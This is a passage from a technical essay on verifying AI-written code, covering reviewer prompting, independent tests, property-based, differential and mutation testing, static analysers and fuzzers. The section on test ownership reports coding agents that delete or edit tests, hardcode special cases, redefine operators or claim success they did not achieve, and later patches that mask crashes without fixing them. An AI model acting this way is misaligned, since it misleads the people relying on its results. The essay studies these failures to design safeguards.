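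*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) uses refuters on a much larger task. Over 31 days, agents searched security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard for defects, while other agents tried to disprove each candidate. The refuters first saw each claim without the argument for it, so that a persuasive argument couldn't anchor them. They eliminated about 79% of some 171 candidates. Maintainers and standards bodies accepted many of the remaining candidates, which is better evidence than a benchmark score. But Agarwal didn't test the process without the refuters or measure how many real defects it missed, and the process changed during the 31 days.

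Its failures are more informative. In one case, ten reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, unanimously confirmed a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL that didn't exist. They had assumed that valid padding meant the program had recovered the real key. A fresh session compiled the library and disproved the finding with a single test. In another case, the agents unanimously dismissed a real overflow in an image library because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for a way to make the attack work, reduced the file to 4.8 kilobytes, and the bug received a public vulnerability number. The same model can therefore find different evidence depending on whether it is told to refute a claim or support it. But unanimous agreement among reviewers told to refute a claim is weak evidence when they share an assumption.

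In a debate, agents answer each other's arguments instead of judging a claim separately. This could expose a bad argument, but it also lets agents pass on mistakes. Agarwal cites research in which one persuasive agent overrode a majority. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Song, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that they did not reliably beat a single agent. Mixing different models was the only change that consistently helped, while giving copies of one model different prompts did not.

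### Reviewing again

If one review misses half the errors, a second might find some of the rest. Song (2026) tested this in *More Rounds, More Noise*, using the same 30 samples and 150 planted errors. In one version, the first reviewer asked questions, a separate session answered them as the author, and a new reviewer who could see the questions and answers looked for further errors. In another, the second reviewer started from scratch.

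| | Errors found per sample, of 5 | False alarms per sample | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 53% | 30% |
| Second review after questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 61% | 20% |
| Second review in a fresh session | 3.10 | 9.70 | 62% | 17% |

A second review after questions and answers raised false alarms by 62% and recall by 8 points. It found about one new error for every nine false alarms it added. Song concludes that one round is best, because F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3% overall and from 35.4% to 28.4% on code. (The score for one review is higher than in Song's earlier experiment because the program that matches findings to errors had changed.) A team that would rather check nine extra false alarms than miss another bug might still choose a second round, despite the lower F1.

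Repeated descriptions of the same error also account for part of the fall in precision. Without them, precision would be about 34% for one review, 26% after questions and answers, and 24% with a fresh second review. A tool that merges duplicates could reverse that part of the fall.

Song attributes the false alarms to pressure on the reviewer to report something after it has found most of the real errors. But almost half the planted errors remained after the first review, and the second reviewer raised false alarms while overlooking real errors. This is what one would expect if repeating the review mainly lowers the reviewer's threshold for reporting an error. Some reviewers also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the code, and instructing them not to do so only partly solved the problem.

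### Trained critics and the value of precision

A model can also be trained to look for faults. In June 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code. Annotators preferred its critiques to human ones on code into which people had inserted bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can search the repository and run code. They write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

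Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They express the value of a finding as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking any finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. In the earlier example, the neutral reviewer's 140 findings would save 1,150 minutes overall, while the adversarial reviewer's 335 would lose 800. Adversarial framing would beat the neutral prompt only if catching a bug saved more than 190 minutes. A saving that large is plausible for software that handles payments, but less so for a personal script. Even then, the neutral reviewer with a lower threshold would do better than the adversarial one.

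The best threshold also depends on who receives the findings. Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive critics when training a model, since nobody has to read each false alarm. For deployed review, they want fewer, more reliable comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the default review prompt in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool contains a similar instruction to report only important findings.

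OpenAI's results also separate the two effects distinguished by signal detection theory fairly well. Changing the instructions, from reporting only critical problems the reviewer was certain of to sharing as many findings as possible, traded precision against recall. Giving GPT-5 access to the repository and the ability to run code let it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved the results further. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This is only a rough guide to precision, because developers may ignore valid comments or make unnecessary changes. *CR-Bench* (2026) also separates noise from comments that are useful but don't identify a bug.

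### What framing can do about shared misses

The best argument for adversarial framing is that models are often too lenient. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models were more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people. Agarwal cites a study by Jain and colleagues in which AI judges recognised 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A lower threshold for reporting faults would help a reviewer like that, even if the reviewer got no better at telling valid code from invalid code. The lower threshold would also help counter a model's bias towards code it has just written, although a fresh session removes much of that bias with fewer false alarms.

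This is compatible with Jin and Chen's finding that models reject too much correct code. How readily a reviewer rejects code to begin with depends on the model, the prompt and the task, so the same instruction could make one reviewer more accurate but lead another to reject too much correct code. A team should find out how often its reviewer rejects sound changes before telling it to be more suspicious.

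The argument against framing is that it doesn't change the model's weights. Zietsman's *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes a writer and reviewer from the same model family as "two samples from the same prior". If both take "between" to include the last day, telling the reviewer that the function contains a bug won't reveal the firm's rule. The reviewer may instead flag public holidays or time zones, giving the team a false alarm in addition to the error both models missed.

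Several results fit this argument. Without a list of flaws, the model that Ulesov and colleagues tested readily reported faults, flagging 45 of 48 clean programs, yet it still failed to detect 13 flaws. OpenAI's writer and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex, though the bugs may have differed in difficulty. The test also included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so it left out any that the earlier reviewer had missed.

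But a reviewer with the same weights as the writer doesn't always miss the same bugs. The list of flaws let a model find errors it had overlooked, and one of Agarwal's agents found an attack that others had dismissed. A model may know enough to recognise a bug but not check for it unless prompted. That suggests instructions should name particular checks rather than demand general suspicion. For the hire firm, one check could be: "For every date range, state whether the last day counts and where the requirement says so." A reviewer that followed this instruction would find that the request doesn't say whether the last day counts, even if the reviewer had interpreted the request the same way as the writer. The list of checks would have to come from bugs the writer has made, and it would do little to catch a kind of mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

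## Running tests the writer did not shape

A reviewer that reads the working-days function can misjudge what the loop does. Running the function shows what it returns, whatever the writer or reviewer believes about the word "between". But somebody has to choose the test's input and expected output, and either choice can hide the bug, as these tests of hires in October 2026 show.

| Test | Function returns | Outcome |
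|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 to Saturday 10, expects 5 | 5 | Passes, because the end date isn't a working day |
| Monday 5 to Friday 9, expects 5 | 5 | Passes, because the expected output repeats the misreading |
| Monday 5 to Friday 9, expects 4 | 5 | Fails and exposes the bug |

A writer that misread "between" will probably write the second test, and so will a reviewer that gets the expected output by tracing the code. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, examined tools such as CoverUp, which are designed to produce tests that pass. On faulty code, such tools can keep tests that confirm the bug and reject tests that would reveal it. Here they would keep the first two tests and discard the third. Keeping only passing tests makes sense for protecting code that already works, but not for reviewing a new change.

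### Tests written with the faulty code in view

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eleven models to write tests for short programming problems. When the prompt contained the task description and a correct solution, 73.9% of the tests expected the right output. When the solution was incorrect, 47.1% did, and the share of bugs that the tests detected fell from 47.4% to 38.1%. On 41 tasks from real projects, where the prompt contained only code, the share of bugs detected was 13.5% with correct code and 7.1% with incorrect code.

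A team that doesn't know whether its code is correct can't choose to show the model correct code, so the more useful comparison is with the description alone. The published results for the three sets of short problems average to a 40.6% detection rate with the description alone, only slightly better than with the description and incorrect code. But these tests ran against a separate collection of incorrect solutions, so the figures don't show how often a model caught the bug in its prompt. Huang and colleagues also found that a model's own code misled it less than other code did, which is some evidence against models being especially blind to their own bugs.

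Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, criticise a measure in the 2024 study that treated every test that passed on faulty code as a sign that the code had misled the model. Most bugs affect only some inputs, and over 90% of the tests that passed on faulty code also passed on the corrected code. They therefore count a test as misguided only if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, like the second test in the table above. They had 11 models write tests for 318 methods from open-source Java projects, each with a real bug and the developers' fix. When the models saw the fixed code, 0.46% of their tests were misguided and 8.51% could expose the bug. The table shows the results without the fix.

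| What the model saw, besides the method's signature and surrounding class | Misguided tests | Tests that expose the bug | Methods whose bug at least one test exposed, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| The buggy code and a description derived from it | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Only the derived description | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |

The models exposed bugs in more methods when they couldn't see the method's code. Adding a description helped much more when the code was absent. A stronger model may not be safer, because models that wrote a larger share of bug-exposing tests when given fixed code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests when given buggy code (correlation 0.72).

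The description in this experiment was a docstring written by a model that had read the buggy code and been told to describe what the code was meant to do. This can work when the method's name or general knowledge reveals the intended behavior. For the working-days function, the model would probably write that both dates count, and the buggy code would then pass the tests.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, came closer to studying a writer that tests its own work. They collected faulty programs that models had written for short tasks, inserted each into a conversation as the model's own reply, and asked the model for tests. Across five models, these tests detected about 14% of the faults. Tests the models wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone detected 25%.

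The benefit seems to come from hiding the code rather than from starting a fresh session. Compared with a fresh session that contained only the description, detection was 13.2 points lower in a fresh session that also contained the faulty program, and 11.7 points lower in the original conversation.

Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests left a gap of about 13 points. Writing more tests didn't close it either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to check its work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. In many cases, tests from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than other tests did, so they probably detected more faults because their expected outputs were better.

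Even so, they missed three faults in four. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly reports that tests written by language models detected at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even when the models had inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. Both studies left out the easiest faults, so detection would be higher on an ordinary mix of faults.

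### Writing tests from the specification

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a procedure that keeps the tests separate from the writer. For a single function, a team could apply it like this:

1. Give a fresh session the specification and the function's name and parameters, but not its code.
2. Ask it to list what the specification leaves open, and get answers from the person responsible for the requirement.
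3. Ask it for tests, each with the requirement that justifies its expected output.
4. Freeze the tests and store them where the writer can't see or change them.
5. Run them. For each failure, send the writer the input, the result and the requirement, but not the test or a fix.
6. Let the writer dispute any failure that contradicts the specification, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

After step 4, the session can read the code and add more tests, but it can't change the frozen ones. It leaves repairs to the writer, because repairing the code would make it a second writer.

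For the hire firm, the session might produce the test "Friday 9 October to Monday 12 October is one day". The function returns two, so the writer would receive those dates, the result and the rule that the return day doesn't count. If the specification said only "between" and nobody had answered the question in step 2, the new session's test would probably also expect two.

Sion and April tested a version of this on three small services, such as a room-booking system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the programs and the tests in all four rows below. The programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the researchers evaluated the tests using 46 planted faults.

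| Tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| By the writer | 85.1% |
| By a fresh session with only the specification | 90.6% |
| By a fresh session with the specification and the code | 93.7% |
| By a fresh session with the specification first and the code later | 95.4% |

In a comparison of the first and last rows, the fresh session did better on 11 faults, the writer did better on one, and they tied on 34. The difference is statistically significant, but it rests on few faults, and one of the three services showed no difference. GPT-5.5 detected 85.1% with the last row's procedure, but a single pair of models can't show whether its provider or its ability explains that result.

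Because the writer's programs were correct, the experiment measured gaps in the writer's tests, not shared misreadings. For example, one service used a key to prevent duplicate payments. The writer correctly tied the key to the user rather than the login session, but never tested this. When the researchers changed the code to tie the key to the session, all the writer's tests still passed. Seeing the code did no harm here, unlike in the experiments with faulty code, because there was no bug to copy into the tests.

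Some independent tests are wrong. In this study, 0.7–2.3% of the fresh sessions' tests failed on a correct program, mostly because they required something the specification left open. Because each run used many tests, the full procedure blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs. The researchers originally counted 14, but then found that their software couldn't run a common type of test and had recorded each one as a failure. In one run, the writer had objected to these failures and correctly identified the cause. A team should therefore investigate a failing test before blaming the code.

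### Property-based testing

A test with a fixed example checks one input. In property-based testing, someone states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a program generates many inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. QuickCheck, a Haskell tool published in 2000, was an early example, and Hypothesis does the same for Python.

For the working-days function, one useful rule concerns splitting a hire in two. If a customer collects equipment on date a, returns it on date b, collects it again the same day and returns it on date c, the bill should be the same as for a single hire from a to c:

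count(a, c) = count(a, b) + count(b, c)

This follows from the firm's rule. The customer doesn't pay for b as a return day but does pay for it as a collection day, so it counts once, as it would in the middle of a longer hire. In Hypothesis, the test looks like this:

```python
some_date = dates(date(2026, 1, 1), date(2027, 12, 31))

@given(some_date, some_date, some_date)
def test_split_hire(x, y, z):
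    a, b, c = sorted([x, y, z])
    whole = working_days_between(a, c)
    parts = working_days_between(a, b) + working_days_between(b, c)
    assert whole == parts
```

The table splits the hire from Monday 5 to Friday 9 October on Wednesday 7 October, under each reading of "between".

| Reading | Whole hire | Two parts | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates count | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | No |
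| Only the start date counts | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes |
| Only the end date counts | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes |
| Neither date counts | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | No |

The first reading counts Wednesday twice, and the last omits it. The faulty function breaks the rule whenever b is a working day, so Hypothesis would find an exception almost immediately and then search for a simpler one. In the simplest exception, all three dates are the same working day, so the function counts one day for the whole hire but a total of two for its two parts.

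The rule can't distinguish the firm's reading from the opposite one, in which the customer pays for the return day but not the collection day. A hire from Friday 9 to Saturday 10 October can, because the customer pays for one day under the firm's reading and nothing under the other. A function that always returned zero would also satisfy the rule. A team should therefore combine rules with a few examples that a person has approved.

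Whoever states the rule decides what counts as correct. A writer that thinks both dates count could subtract the shared day from the right-hand side, and its function would pass. But it might instead write the simpler rule, because lengths of time normally add up this way, and not notice that its own reading violates it. Stating the requirement in a second form gives another chance to catch the misreading, though none of the experiments here measured how often that happens.

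*PBT-Bench* (2026) provides better evidence that models can write useful rules in general. Its 100 problems, drawn from 40 Python libraries, contain planted bugs that the libraries' own tests miss but that a rule from the documentation should expose. The best agent found 83% of the bugs. Using a prompt for property-based testing instead of a plainer one changed the share of bugs that models found by between −8 and +42 percentage points. Stronger models didn't consistently gain more or less. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gain came from telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification, not from giving it a list of rule types.

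Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used two AI systems to test ten established programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports by other people. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23. The confirmed reports show that such tests can find bugs that the developers of mature software had missed. The study doesn't show how many bugs the tests missed. Specialised testing tools reached more of the code in the compilers and the PostgreSQL database.

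### Comparing two implementations

Differential testing runs two programs that should behave identically on the same inputs and looks for differences, so it needs no expected outputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if the programs disagree, at least one of them must have a bug.

NumPy's busday_count would work well for the hire firm, because it leaves out the end date. A script could run both functions on thousands of pairs of dates, and they would disagree whenever the hire ended on a working day. If the team chose Excel's NETWORKDAYS instead, which includes the end date, the functions would agree on every hire and the test would miss the bug. Somebody who knows the firm's rule therefore has to choose the second program.

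Some disagreements don't matter. For example, if the end date comes before the start date, busday_count can return a negative number while the working-days function returns zero, and the firm's rule doesn't cover this case. *CornerCase* (2026), which compares implementations of network protocols, reports that some differences come from incorrect settings or from behaviour that the specification arguably permits. It uses a language model to rank the differences by how likely they are to be real bugs. This saves time, but the result again depends on a model's judgment.

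When there is no trusted program to compare against, a team can ask a model to write several programs for the same task and compare their outputs. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) tested this with 16 models on two sets of short problems. The programs disagreed on about two thirds of the tasks where the model made errors. On the rest, they agreed but were still wrong.

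Suppose a model reads "between" inclusively 80% of the time and writes five programs in separate sessions. All five will count both dates 33% of the time, and comparing them then won't reveal the ambiguity. In nearly all other cases, the programs will disagree, and the team can ask the firm which reading it meant. The team shouldn't just use the majority's answer, because the inclusive reading would win 94% of the time, whichever reading the firm meant.

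A team that changes existing code already has a second implementation to compare against, the version before the change. *DiffTestGen* (2026) uses a language model to write tests aimed at the changed lines and runs them on both versions. It found differences in behaviour in 78.2% of the pull requests examined, including some regressions that the best earlier tools had missed. Many changes are meant to alter behaviour, so someone still has to decide which differences are mistakes. The method also can't help with a new function, which has no earlier version.

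### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks how well a program's tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault such as `<` in place of `<=`, and runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails on it. If a mutant survives, the tests miss that kind of fault.

Suppose the only test of the working-days function is a hire from Monday to Saturday. A mutant with `< 6` in place of `< 5` returns six, so the test kills it. A mutant with `<` in place of `<=` still returns five and survives, because no test ends on a working day. The reviewer should then add a test for a hire from Monday to Friday and work out what output to expect.

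If the reviewer copies the faulty function's answer, five, into the new test, the test will kill the mutant, which is the correct program. The tests would then kill both mutants, but the buggy version would pass and the fixed version would fail. Mutation testing can show that the tests don't check the last day, but not whether the last day should count, so the reviewer has to get the expected output from the specification.

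In Sion and April's experiment, the fresh sessions that read the code also received up to six surviving mutants and could write tests to kill them. Across all runs of the full procedure, the tests detected planted faults 220 times. Of these detections, 27 came only from tests written from the specification, 7 came only from tests written in this later stage, and 186 came from both. At most 3% of detections therefore depended on the mutants, and possibly fewer, because some of the 7 may have come from reading the code.

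A high mutation score is also only a rough guide. The writer's own tests killed 95% of mutants in the median service, but they detected only 85% of the planted faults overall. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, has a similar weakness, because a test can run a faulty line and still expect the wrong answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage correlated moderately to strongly with bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but the relationship didn't hold when they wrote tests from faulty code.

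### Letting the reviewer run code

A reviewer that is allowed to run code can use any of these methods, while one that can only read has to predict the results. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it was given both the ability to run code and access to the repository, so running code may explain only part of the improvement. In Agarwal's project, one test disproved a supposed OpenSSL vulnerability that ten reviewers had confirmed by reasoning alone.

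Running code shouldn't replace reading it. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) compared two AI tools on the same code. One read the parts of a program that existing tests didn't reach and reported possible bugs. The other, CoverUp, wrote tests for those parts. The reports alone identified 64 valid bugs, the tests alone identified 50, and only 6 bugs appeared in both. CoverUp is designed to raise coverage, not to find bugs, so a reviewer who ran code with a better method might have found more. But the small overlap is consistent with the railway signalling experiment, in which code readers and testers tended to miss different faults.

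Some teams may want to count a finding only if the reviewer provides a failing test. This would remove many false alarms. For example, a reviewer that claims `weekday() < 5` drops Fridays would have to write a test for a Friday, and the test would pass. A failing test also gives the writer something definite to fix and can stay in the project to catch the bug if it returns.

The rule would also discard real bugs that the reviewer can't reproduce. In *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022), a model tried to turn human-written bug reports into failing tests and succeeded for 33.5% of the bugs. At that rate, the adversarial reviewer in the earlier example would keep only about 22 of its 65 real findings, though newer models would probably do better. Bugs that depend on timing or an outside service would probably be discarded most often, because they are hard to reproduce in a short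 test.

A failing test proves only that the code and the test disagree. If a reviewer wrongly excludes both the start and end dates, it will calculate three days for the hire from Monday to Friday, and its test will fail on correct code. The model in the 2022 study was only 71.4% accurate at identifying which of its tests had reproduced the reported bug. It seems better to require both a failing test and the sentence in the specification that justifies the expected output, and to list serious findings without a test separately for a person to check.

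### Who should own the tests

A coding agent that has to make tests pass may change the tests instead of the code. It could delete the test that expects four days, or change the four to a five. If it can see the test but not edit it, it can add a special case to the function:

```python
if start == date(2026, 10, 5) and end == date(2026, 10, 9):
    return 4
```

The test now passes, and the function is wrong for nearly every other hire that ends on a working day.

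Sion and April describe two benchmarks in which agents behaved like this. ImpossibleBench gives agents tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. The shortcuts ranged from deleting tests to redefining operators, which can make a comparison succeed whatever the values are. SpecBench gives agents one set of tests and withholds another that checks how features work together. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the gap grew with program size. Some programs had memorised the visible inputs.

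Not every agent does this on every task. In Sion and April's experiment, the writer's final programs passed all the hidden tests in every run. The tasks were small and the specifications precise, so an honest solution was feasible.

If the tests are read-only, the writer can't edit them but can still add special cases to pass them. Hiding the tests makes special cases much harder to write, though each failure the team reports reveals one more input. Property-based tests help because they can generate new dates on every run. The team can also set aside a few tests, use them only to decide whether to accept the change, and never report their failures in detail.

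The same protection must also cover everything else that affects the result, including test data, configuration files and the program that runs the tests. The safest way to run the protected tests is on a clean copy of the code, in an environment the writer can't alter. Jarmak recommends tying each result to the exact versions of the code, the tests and the environment, because even a genuine pass may come from an earlier version of the change.

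Whoever owns the specification should approve the expected outputs and any later change to them. The writer may be right that a changed requirement has made a test out of date, but it should have to request the test change separately. The writer can still create its own tests while it works. Sion and April treat these as development aids and don't count them as evidence for a release.

### When a benchmark's tests are too weak

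Benchmarks also depend on tests that wrong code can pass. HumanEval and MBPP, which many of these experiments use, originally had few tests per problem. According to Sion and April, the measured share of correct solutions fell substantially when the EvalPlus project added many more tests.

Extra tests can also be too strict. Sion and April tried 20 problems from EvalPlus, and the only apparent failure came from a hidden test that required a particular result for a negative number, although the problem didn't specify what that result should be. A benchmark score is reliable only if the benchmark's tests reject wrong programs and accept every program that meets the specification.

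An agent's own report is much weaker evidence than even imperfect tests. Jarmak describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work on every attempt, but external checks found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

Weak tests also affect studies of AI reviewers. Khullar and colleagues' experiment and the RETRACE evaluation both relied on SWE-bench's tests. If a wrong patch passed those tests, a reviewer that correctly rejected it would appear to have raised a false alarm. A team that measures its own conditional miss rate has a similar problem, even if the writer had no part in the tests, because the team can't count bugs that the tests miss.

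## Checking with analysers and proofs

Somebody has to choose a test's inputs and expected outputs. Compilers, static analysers, fuzzers and proof checkers need less help, because they apply fixed rules to whatever program they get. They share no weights with the writer, and a confident change description doesn't affect them. But the writer's misreading of the task can still affect the verdict if it gets into a tool's settings or the statement to be proved.

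| Tool | Question it settles | Result for the working-days function |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Does each operation get the kind of value it needs? | No error |
| Static analyser | Could a listed dangerous pattern occur on some path through the code? | No warning |
| Fuzzer | Does any generated input crash the program? | A crash for hires that end on 31 December 9999 |
| Proof checker | Does the code meet a contract written in logic? | Depends on the contract |

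### Compilers and type checkers

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker, which is often part of the compiler, checks that each operation gets values of a suitable type. If the invoicing code passed the return date to the working-days function as text, a type checker would report the mistake every time. But it would accept either `<=` or `<`, because both are valid ways to compare two dates.

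Models make many mistakes that a compiler can catch. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that missing imports and incompatible parameter types caused most compilation errors in model-written code. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving the model a compiler cut the number of erroneous solutions from 948 to 334. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a method that blocks badly typed code as the model writes it, which reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Even so, *Trellis* (2026) found that many runs by open-weight models ended with compiler errors in the final patch, so a team should compile each change itself instead of relying on the writing model's report.

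The choice of language affects how much the compiler can catch. About 17% of the Rust compilation errors in *Unreliable in Practice?* were violations of the language's ownership and lifetime rules, which control how parts of a program may use memory. A C compiler accepts many equivalent mistakes, leaving the reviewer to find them. Even if the writer makes these mistakes just as often in Rust, they are much less likely to go undetected.

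### Tracing untrusted data to a dangerous call

A static analyser examines code without running it. Many security analysers trace data from sources, where untrusted values enter the program, to sinks, where they can do damage. Suppose the hire firm's website takes a customer's name from a form and inserts it into a database query. An attacker could type a database command instead of a name. The analyser follows the value from the form through each variable and function to the query, and raises a warning unless the value passes through a step that its rules define as making it safe.

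An analyser misses a vulnerability if its rules omit the source of the untrusted data or the sink where that data becomes dangerous, or if it loses track of the data between them. It also raises false alarms, because it often can't tell that a path through the code can't occur in practice. Neither weakness depends on how plausible the code looks to a model, so there is little reason to expect an analyser to miss the same bugs as an AI reviewer. But an analyser has no rules for requirements specific to the program, such as how many days a customer has to return an item, so it won't catch code that gets them wrong.

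A clean result from an analyser is weak evidence that code is secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) checked 1,080 samples of model-written code by hand and found that 61% were secure. Semgrep, a widely used analyser, classified 60% as secure, but only 65% of its verdicts matched the human ones. For another analyser, CodeQL, 61% matched, the same share that a tool would get by calling every sample secure. If these figures describe simple secure-or-insecure verdicts, they imply that CodeQL flagged about a quarter of the insecure samples and Semgrep a little over half, and that about half of each tool's warnings were false.

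### When a model filters the warnings

False alarms waste developers' time. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 warnings from Tencent's own analyser, of which 328 were false. Developers spent 10–20 minutes on each. The study's best LLM-based filter removed 94–98% of the false warnings, depending on the model, but it also discarded 12–25% of the real bugs, or about 13 to 26 out of 105.

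That filter supplied the model with conditions that static analysis had extracted from the code. With only a basic prompt, Claude Opus 4 kept 83% of the real bugs but removed only 26% of the false alarms. The warnings that every method misjudged came from functions that averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than usual. This suggests that some code is hard for all these models, so changing the filter's model may not recover the real bugs it wrongly removes.

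Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, point out that dismissing a warning is harder to justify than confirming it. One execution that triggers the error confirms a bug, but dismissing the warning means ruling out every such execution. In their example, both an AI filter and human reviewers had overlooked a bug in a Linux sound driver that lets a loop write past the end of a 16-place array. The loop looks safe because the code first rejects any count above 16, but the count arrives as a 64-bit number that an attacker can make negative. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is below 16. The program then keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which turns the number into 17, and the loop writes past the end of the array.

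The EVIDENT system uses a model to write a harness, a small program that sets up the relevant code so that a precise analyser can examine it. The model does not judge the warning itself. Automatic checks reject a harness that restricts the inputs or skips part of the path in the warning. EVIDENT discards the warning only if the harness passes these checks and the analyser then rules out the error. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5 on 200 warnings about Android drivers.

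| Method | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs removed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex decides | 124 | 18 |
| Codex decides, with instructions to avoid losing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens, which leads a model through structured steps, decides | 127 | 14 |
| Analyser decides, but the model chooses the input values and nothing checks the harness | 116 | 9 |
| Model decides, using a checked harness | 98 | 4 |
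| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

When Codex was told to avoid losing real bugs, it kept seven more of them and only one more false alarm, so the instruction did more than make it keep more warnings in general. But Codex still discarded more than a quarter of the bugs. EVIDENT also lost none with three other models. This is encouraging, but with only 40 bugs, a true loss rate of several per cent would be easy to miss. Li and colleagues also debugged their checks on the same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model.

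When a model makes the final decision about the analyser's warnings, the team hears about a bug only if the analyser flags it and the model believes the warning. The model's blind spot can therefore hide bugs that the analyser caught. The driver-bug results don't show whether models excuse their own mistakes, so even more bugs could be missed if the model that wrote a change also filtered the warnings about it.

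A model can reduce false alarms more safely by improving the analyser's rules. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) refines CodeQL's queries to account for recurring causes of false alarms, and people can inspect and rerun those queries. A bad refinement could still hide bugs, but it would be visible in the query. A model can also suggest additional sources and sinks, as in IRIS, a system that Du and colleagues cite. If the model misses one, the analyser still gives its existing warnings.

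### Fuzzers

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further. Developers usually add sanitizers, checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. A fuzzer therefore needs no expected outputs, but it can't detect a wrong answer that neither crashes the program nor triggers a sanitizer.

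For most pairs of dates, the working-days function returns a plausible number and the fuzzer finds nothing wrong. The function crashes only when a hire ends on 31 December 9999, the last date Python supports, because the loop counts that day and then tries to move to the next one. Changing `<=` to `<` would fix both the crash and the overcharging. But the writer AI could fix only the crash, by rejecting that one date, and the firm would continue to overcharge for other hires.

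This happens with real patches too. *SoK* (2026) analyses the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which automated systems found and repaired vulnerabilities in open-source software. In a separate experiment on the same vulnerabilities, 20 of 53 patches by Claude Code passed the build, the crash test and the project's tests, but experts who read them found they were wrong. The same was true of 26 of 57 patches by a simpler agent. Some patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, such as by adding an arbitrary limit to an infinite loop. These agents ran on 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

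The competition also provides some of the best evidence on how fuzzers and models complement each other. In laboratory runs, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. It found 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, partly because the Java programs needed inputs in more complex formats. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed. Models could work out the required format from the source code and construct a suitable input. Fifteen of the 22 came from tasks in which the system was given a recent code change, much as a code reviewer would be.

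Some of the bugs that neither found required several exact encryption steps, and the models' errors accumulated across them. Others were hangs that repeatedly stopped the fuzzer before it reached anything deeper. But the competing systems contained fuzzers themselves, so the 22 extra bugs show the value of the combination, not what a model would find alone. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a newer combined system that found 36 of 40 competition vulnerabilities, compared with 26 for Claude Code. The system's developers made that comparison, and the two systems differ in more than whether they use a fuzzer.

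Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* similarly reports that some of the less serious bugs Claude found overlapped with what fuzzing usually finds, but others were kinds of logic error that fuzzers had not uncovered. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of the 423 security bugs fixed in April 2026 to that model. Only about 37 came from Mozilla's other internal methods, such as fuzzing. Triggering one bug required a table with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years.

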